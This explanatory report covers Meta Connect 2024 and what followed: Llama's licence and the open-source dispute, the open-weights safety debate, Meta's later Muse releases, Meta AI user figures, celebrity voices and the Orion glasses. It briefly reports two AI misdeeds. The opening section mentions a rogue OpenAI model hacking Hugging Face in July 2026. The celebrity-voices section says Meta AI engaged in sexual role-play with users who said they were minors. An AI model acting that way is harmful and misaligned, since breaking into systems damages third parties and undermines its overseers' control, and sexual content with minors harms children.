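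His claim about customization was sound from the start. A company that fine-tunes Llama keeps the resulting weights, while OpenAI let customers fine-tune some of its models but kept the weights on its own servers. By August 2024, people had published more than 60,000 modified Llama models on Hugging Face.

Trust is harder to judge. With downloaded weights, a hospital can keep patient records on its own machines, and the model will not change without warning. But without the training data, nobody outside Meta can check what the model learned from. Control over the model proved useful in July 2026. After a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself because closed models restricted cybersecurity work.

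### The licence and the Linux comparison

Anyone may use Linux for any purpose. Its licence requires people who distribute a modified version to share their source code on the same terms. Thousands of contributors own parts of the code, so no single company can change those terms. Llama 3.2, by contrast, came with a contract written by Meta, the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), which refers to "Meta's proprietary Llama 3.2".

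The licence was free, but a company needed Meta's permission if its products and those of its affiliates together had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release. Meta could refuse for any reason. The test applied only on the release date, so a start-up that passed the threshold later would keep its rights. Anyone who distributed a product containing Llama had to display "Built with Llama", and anyone who used Llama's output to train another model for distribution had to begin that model's name with "Llama". A user who sued Meta claiming that Llama infringed their intellectual property would lose the licence.

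Users also had to follow Meta's *Use Policy*, which bans fake reviews and passing off the model's output as human work, among other things. Few people would defend fake reviews, but Linux comes with no such conditions, and misconduct is left to the law.

In the same policy, Meta withheld the rights to the vision models from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. End users of finished products were exempt, so an American company could sell Europeans an app built on the 11B model, but a Berlin start-up could not build one. Durner found in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* that Hugging Face also blocked downloads from the EU. Quartz stated that the new model was available everywhere except the EU, but the restriction did not cover the 1B and 3B text models.

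Meta had told the news site Axios in July that it would hold back its multimodal models because of the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation. Slator's *Llama 3.2 Launch* connects the decision to the EU's data protection law and to a dispute with regulators over Meta's plan to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta kept the exclusion for Llama 4.

The Open Source Initiative had already accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions" when it released Llama 2. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, it objected that the newer licences kept the old restrictions and added more, such as the European exclusion. Clegg's reply that nobody owns the phrase "open source" does not address what users are allowed to do.

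The larger weakness in the Linux comparison is that Llama's development depends on one company. Many companies that rely on Linux employ people to improve it, and if one stopped, the others could continue. Outsiders can adapt a Llama model, but only Meta has the training data and the budget to make its successor. A developer who built on Llama in 2024 was relying on Meta's willingness to keep releasing models, which is the kind of dependence Zuckerberg wanted to avoid with Apple.

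### The argument about safety

Critics in AI safety object that a developer cannot take back weights it has released. TIME reports their view that open models had already contributed to harms such as deepfakes and that more powerful ones could do much worse. *The debate over open versus closed AI models is 'ridiculous'* (Hays, 2024) describes a more specific worry, that Chinese researchers had reportedly used Llama to build a model for military use. When asked about safety on stage that December, Manohar Paluri, a Meta vice president, talked about the benefits of openness instead.

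Zuckerberg answered it in his July letter, arguing that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can keep bad actors in check because they have more computing power. He developed the idea in the 2026 essay, arguing that one person with a superhuman hacking model could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, defenders would use theirs to find and fix the weaknesses first.

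This is most plausible for software, where defenders can search their own code and send a fix to millions of machines, though even there it depends on how quickly people install the fix. It is much weaker for biological weapons, since having more computing power than an attacker does not produce a vaccine in time. Zuckerberg proposes controlling dangerous materials and speeding up the approval of treatments, and writes that if harmful examples emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". But as critics point out, Meta could adjust only its future releases.

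### What Meta released afterwards

Zuckerberg never promised to release everything, and told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel so in April 2024. But he sounded more cautious on 30 July 2025, when he wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to release less, and was proved right the following spring.

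| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 6 December 2024 | Llama 3.3 70B | Released under a Llama licence |
| 5 April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Released under a Llama licence |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Kept private |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, 30B | Released under Apache 2.0 |
| August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Private at launch, with a promise to release them |
| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Undecided at launch |
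| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open, 816B | Released under the Muse Model License |

In December 2024 Paluri called it "ridiculous" to imagine a world where companies "enclose AI and have an API for intelligence". Sixteen months later Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, and its developer site now offers a Meta Model API. Zuckerberg also plans to charge people who want extra computing power. His earlier argument that Meta could release its models openly because it did not sell access to them no longer fully applies.

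In the August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models". Muse Glimmer, which came out the same day, has the most open terms of any major Meta language model. Its licence, Apache 2.0, is a standard open source licence with no user limit and no use policy, so Meta can do without Llama's restrictions when it wants to. But Glimmer is a small model that Meta distilled from the larger Muse Spark.

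Meta has been more guarded with its best models. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 when it released the model. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, called it better than any current Chinese model. If he was right, publishing the weights could have put Meta back in front among open-weight developers.

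Six weeks later, Meta instead released a version of the older 1.2. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) explains that it is built on the same base model as 1.3, with extra safety training meant to make it resist misuse without a hosted service's filters. The same post announces tools for fine-tuning the model, and a user could remove that training by fine-tuning. Meta advertises Muse Spark Open as the most capable open-weight model from the United States, a claim that excludes Chinese models. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the licence has "limited commercial terms", under which "many developers" can use the model for free. As with Llama, some companies will need a separate agreement with Meta.

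## Meta AI, the Orion glasses and the press coverage

Most people who use Meta's models do so without downloading them, through Meta AI, the assistant that Meta launched in 2023 and built into Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In the keynote, Zuckerberg claimed that the assistant had a very large audience and announced new voices for it. He ended with Orion, the kind of glasses on which he hopes people will one day use the assistant.

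### Counting Meta AI's users

Zuckerberg said that Meta AI had almost 500 million monthly active users, according to Quartz, and that it was on track to become the world's most used AI assistant by the end of 2024. According to VentureBeat, he added that "it's probably already there". Meta's written recap, *Meta Connect 2024*, gives lower figures of more than 400 million people a month and 185 million a week. The two monthly figures could both be correct, but the lower one was probably older, because Zuckerberg had posted the recap's two numbers in late August.

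Reporters tended to round up the number of Meta AI users. Peters, Heath and colleagues (2024), in The Verge's live blog *Everything announced at Meta Connect 2024*, reported 500 million monthly users. Ortutay (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg shows off holographic AR glasses prototype* for the Associated Press, reported "500 million users" without specifying a time period.

A monthly active user is someone who used the product at least once in a month, but Meta did not define "used" when it gave its figures. The definition matters because Meta AI is inside apps that people open anyway. *Meta Releases Llama 3.2—and Gives Its AI a Voice*, Wired's report on the day, notes that Meta had made the assistant part of the search bar in Instagram and Messenger. A person who typed one question there while looking for a friend's profile may have counted as much as someone who talked to the assistant every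 evening. People who used ChatGPT generally had to open its app or website on purpose.

More than 3.2 billion people used at least one of Meta's apps each day that September, so even 500 million monthly users means that fewer than one in six of its users tried the assistant.

The claim to first place is hard to check because OpenAI counted ChatGPT's users by the week. The table gives the figures the two companies announced.

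| Date | Meta AI | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Late August 2024 | Over 400 million monthly, 185 million weekly | Over 200 million weekly |
| 25 September 2024 | Almost 500 million monthly | |
| 30 October 2024 | Over 500 million monthly | |
| December 2024 | Nearly 600 million monthly | 300 million weekly |
| May 2025 | 1 billion monthly | |
| October 2025 | | 800 million weekly |

ChatGPT was slightly ahead of Meta AI in weekly users, the only measure that both companies published before the keynote. Meta AI may well have led in monthly users, but OpenAI gave no monthly figure to compare. Meta AI had less than half as many weekly users as monthly users, which suggests that many people used it only occasionally.

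If that proportion still held in December, Meta AI had about 280 million weekly users, against ChatGPT's 300 million. The assumption is too rough to show which had more. The gap was clearer by October 2025, when ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. To match that, Meta AI would have needed four in five of its billion monthly users to return every week.

In Meta's own transcript of the October 2024 earnings call, Zuckerberg tells investors that the assistant had "more than 500 monthly actives". The word "million" is missing there but appears in MarketBeat's *Meta Platforms Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024). When the count reached a billion, Meta attributed the growth to the assistant's place inside its apps, according to Nerdschalk's *Meta AI reaches 1 billion monthly users as AI assistant adoption soars*.

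On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said that the number of people using Meta AI each day had risen 60% since Meta rebuilt it around Muse Spark, and that more of them used it in WhatsApp than anywhere else. Readers can't calculate the total from that percentage without the starting number.

A much smaller figure from October 2026 is easier to interpret. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's new personal agent. Setting up an account is more deliberate than typing into a search bar, though it doesn't show that the person kept using the agent.

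### The celebrity voices

The main addition to Meta AI at Connect was speech. Users could talk to the assistant in all four apps and hear it answer, optionally in the voice of Awkwafina, Kristen Bell, John Cena, Judi Dench or Keegan-Michael Key. Zuckerberg asked the Awkwafina voice on stage whether live demos were risky, and Peters and colleagues thought the reply sounded natural. The voices were for English speakers in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said on the October call that the feature was fully available there. Meta AI's new ability to discuss and edit users' photos launched only in the United States.

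Other demonstrations were further from release. Zuckerberg, wearing the Ray-Ban glasses, talked with the Mexican fighter Brandon Moreno while the software translated between English and Spanish. He also questioned an AI version of Don Allen Stevenson III, who makes videos about technology. Ortutay reported that when asked about cattle ranching, it replied that its expertise was in "technology and design, not agriculture".

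Meta had given celebrities' faces to text chatbots in 2023, and few people took to them. Siegler expected the new voices to be "inevitably sunset in six months", but they lasted longer. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta AI would take part in sexual role-play in the celebrities' voices, even with users who said they were minors. Meta then restricted explicit conversation in those voices. In October 2025 it added the voice of the Indian actor Deepika Padukone.

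### How Orion worked

Headsets such as Meta's Quest and Apple's Vision Pro cover the eyes and show the wearer a video of the room. Orion has clear lenses, so the wearer sees the room directly, with digital images laid over it. The hard part is getting a large, bright picture into a lens thin enough to wear.

Meta describes its solution in *Orion*, published that day. Tiny projectors in the frame shine an image into each lens. The light travels through the lens by bouncing between its two surfaces until microscopic structures deflect it towards the eye. Light leaks out unless it hits the surface at a large enough angle from the perpendicular, which is more than about 42 degrees in ordinary glass but only about 22 degrees in silicon carbide, the material Meta chose. A silicon carbide lens can therefore carry light over a wider range of angles, which allows a wider picture. Orion's picture covers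 about 70 degrees of the wearer's view.

Alex Heath of The Verge tried the glasses before the keynote. He found the field of view wider than in any augmented-reality glasses he had worn, and had to get quite close to a virtual object before its edges disappeared. Heath writes in *Meta's big tease* that the glasses weigh 98 grams, just within Meta's 100-gram limit. They are heavier than typical spectacles but lighter than a typical headset.

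Meta kept the glasses' weight down by moving much of the computing into a separate wireless "puck" that the wearer carries in a pocket or bag. The puck runs the apps, while the glasses themselves track the wearer's hands, eyes and position in the room, because any delay in tracking would make the images drift. The glasses stop working if they are more than about 12 feet from the puck. The battery lasts about two hours.

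The wearer controls Orion by looking at something and making a small hand gesture. A wristband detects the electrical signals from moving muscles (electromyography), and a processor in the band translates them into commands. Touching the thumb to the index finger selects an item, touching it to the middle finger opens or closes the menu, and flicking it scrolls. The band doesn't rely on cameras, so Heath could use it with his hand in his jacket pocket.

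He also played a version of Pong against Zuckerberg and asked Meta AI for a smoothie recipe. It labelled the ingredients on the table and showed the recipe in a floating window. Meta staff guided most of this, and computers in the room could trigger some of the effects, but he departed from the staff's instructions often enough to satisfy himself that the device was real.

### Why Meta did not sell it

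Heath reports that in 2018 Meta planned to sell Orion and ship tens of thousands of pairs by about 2024, but that Zuckerberg shelved the release in 2022, when the company was cutting costs. The prototype still contains parts meant for the version Meta planned to sell, including a cellular modem and a GPS receiver that the company left switched off.

The obstacle was the cost of making the glasses, roughly $10,000 a pair, which was high mostly because so many of the silicon carbide lenses came out faulty. "You can't imagine how horrible the yields are," Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, told Heath. When Meta began the design, it counted on other companies adopting silicon carbide too and bringing its price down, but they did not. Meta made about 1,000 pairs for its own developers and for demonstrations.

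The $10,000 figure was soon widely repeated, but the reports trace back to few sources. Slashdot's *Meta Unveils AR Glasses Prototype* credits The Verge, and Engadget's *Meta's Orion prototype offers a glimpse into our AR future* says only that the glasses "reportedly" cost that much. Axios' *Hands on with Meta's Orion glasses* (2024) gives a vaguer "thousands of dollars". The estimate is credible because Heath had interviewed the executives responsible, but the later articles do not independently confirm it.

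In its own post, Meta presented the decision as a choice to develop the technology internally "rather than rushing to put it on shelves". It said it still had to sharpen the images, shrink the frame and lower the price. Zuckerberg told Heath that the first consumer model would come in a few years. Meta planned to make this cheaper version without silicon carbide and with a somewhat narrower field of view, although the wide view was what had most impressed the people who tried Orion.

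### Llama on the glasses, and what Meta has sold since

Meta's recap connects its glasses to Llama 3.2 in a single phrase, describing the 1B and 3B models as built for devices "like a smartphone or, eventually, a pair of glasses". Orion used the same Llama model as the Ray-Ban glasses, along with some experimental ones. "Eventually" was accurate, because Meta had worked hard to cut the power needed for hand, eye and position tracking to a few dozen milliwatts, and a 3B model can occupy several gigabytes of a phone's memory. A small model would have fitted more easily in Orion's puck than in the glasses.

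Meta has so far done the opposite. In 2026 it released glasses under its own name, made with the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica, and Zuckerberg said on the July call that they were the first to ship with Muse Spark. The version of Muse Spark that Meta later opened has 816 billion parameters, far too many to run on a pair of glasses, so the assistant has to run on Meta's servers.

The wristband was the first part of Orion to reach customers. Heath's sources had told him that Meta would sell it with simpler glasses, codenamed Hypernova, as early as 2025. Meta released the two together that September as the $799 Meta Ray-Ban Display, which has a small screen in one lens covering about 20 degrees of the view.

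At Connect in September 2026, Meta announced a third generation of Ray-Ban Meta glasses, audio glasses without a camera and a handheld device called Muse Charm (Hindustan Times, *Meta Connect 2026*, 2026). It also announced $1,300 VR Glasses for 2027. These weigh about 100 grams because Meta moved the processor, battery and storage into a puck (Horaczek, *Meta's new $1,300 VR Glasses*, 2026). Orion also uses a puck, but the VR Glasses are a new form of virtual-reality headset. As of that month, Orion remained a development platform that Meta had never sold (Rijo, *Explaining Orion*, 2026).

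Simpler glasses have done better commercially. Zuckerberg said in October 2024 that the transparent Ray-Ban edition shown at Connect had sold out almost immediately and was reselling for over $1,000. In the second quarter of 2026, Reality Labs' revenue rose 16% to $431 million, as growing sales of glasses made up for falling sales of Quest headsets. That is still small by Meta's standards, and the division lost $8.3 billion in the first half of 2024.

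### What reporters led with

Most general coverage treated Connect as a hardware event. Ortutay opened with the headset and the Ray-Ban glasses, moved on to Orion and mentioned Llama once, in a sentence about the voices. Gizmodo's *Everything Announced at Meta Connect 2024* (2024) called Orion the "big news". Engadget's *Everything Announced at Meta Connect 2024* (2024) was less enthusiastic, noting that Meta had no expensive new product for the holiday season, only a cheap headset and a "tease" of glasses that nobody could buy. Quartz began with both devices and AI features, followed immediately by the claim about Meta AI's popularity.

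Outlets with a more technical readership gave Llama more coverage. VentureBeat opened by reporting that Meta's models "can now see". Wired began with Judi Dench and John Cena, but immediately added that vision mattered more to Meta's long-term plans. The Verge covered the glasses and the models in separate stories. Its *Meta releases its first open AI model that can process images* described Meta as "playing catch-up", since OpenAI and Google had launched models that could handle images the year before.

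The analysts Ortutay quoted were mostly impressed. Jeremy Goldman of the research firm Emarketer called the figure of 500 million users "jaw-dropping", a reaction that doesn't account for where those users came across the assistant. Mike Proulx of Forrester, another research firm, thought headsets were too cumbersome to ever become mainstream and glasses had a better chance.

### Two reviews of the same performance

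Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, called it "one of the best tech keynotes in years". He liked that it was live, full of demonstrations and "downright fun", and did not mind that one demonstration failed when a Quest 3S crashed while an audience member was wearing it. Siegler thought Zuckerberg seemed poorly prepared and kept switching between a script and improvisation, as if he were rehearsing. Both men compared the event with Apple's keynotes, which had become polished recordings. Siegler also wanted Apple to return to live events, so the two disagreed about how well Zuckerberg had presented live.

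They also differed on Orion, which Thompson had worn. In his introduction to Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth About Orion and Reality Labs* (2024), he wrote that it made every other such device he had tried, including the Vision Pro, "feel like a mistake". The resolution was low, but he found this hardly mattered when he could see the real room. For the first time, he could imagine not carrying a smartphone. Siegler, relying on other people's accounts, found the demonstrations promising but the frames chunky, and noted that Zuckerberg hurried past the puck.

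Thompson's enthusiasm is good evidence that Orion was comfortable and worked well in a demonstration. It is weaker evidence for his conclusion that the billions spent on Reality Labs had been worth it, because that depends on whether Meta can make such glasses at a price people will pay, which he called "a tall order".

### The open source claim in the press

Few reporters questioned the description of Llama as open source. Quartz printed without comment the comparison with Linux and the remark about closed labs slashing prices, and VentureBeat did the same with the line about an industry standard. The Verge, in its own voice, called Llama 3.2 Meta's "first open-source model" for images. Tom's Guide went further in *Meta AI drops multimodal Llama 3.2* and argued that Llama was significant "because it's open source".

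Wired was more careful. It quoted Zuckerberg's phrase but described the model as "free" and mentioned the restrictions on large-scale commercial use. It also reported that the Allen Institute for AI had released Molmo the same day, with details of its training data and a less restrictive licence than Llama's. Smaller publications were openly sceptical. The New Stack, a site for software developers, questioned the term, and Radio Free Mobile, an analyst's blog, doubted Zuckerberg's claims about price cuts.

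This was partly because reporters were writing about a headset, three kinds of feature for glasses and four models within hours. They would have had to read a licence to check whether Llama is open source, and reconstruct several months of announcements to check what caused a price cut. But the objection to the licence was more than a year old by then, and reporters could have covered it in a single clause, as Wired did.

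Quartz got availability in the European Union wrong, and VentureBeat also made mistakes. It put the heading "Rivaling Claude, GPT4o" above a passage that compared Llama only with the smaller Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. It also said Llama 3.2 could talk back in celebrity voices. The models Meta released produce only text, as *Llama Herd Expands* notes, so a separate system had to turn the words into speech. Meta encouraged this confusion when Li told investors that the voice and photo features were "all built with" Llama 3.2.

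Reporters also made mistakes about the glasses. Quartz wrote that Orion's wristband let people send signals from the brain without using gestures, but the wristband detects gestures. Ortutay called the Ray-Bans "augmented reality" glasses, but the ones on sale in 2024 had no display. Siegler first wrote that a cable connected Orion to its puck, like the one between the Vision Pro and its battery, and then added a correction.
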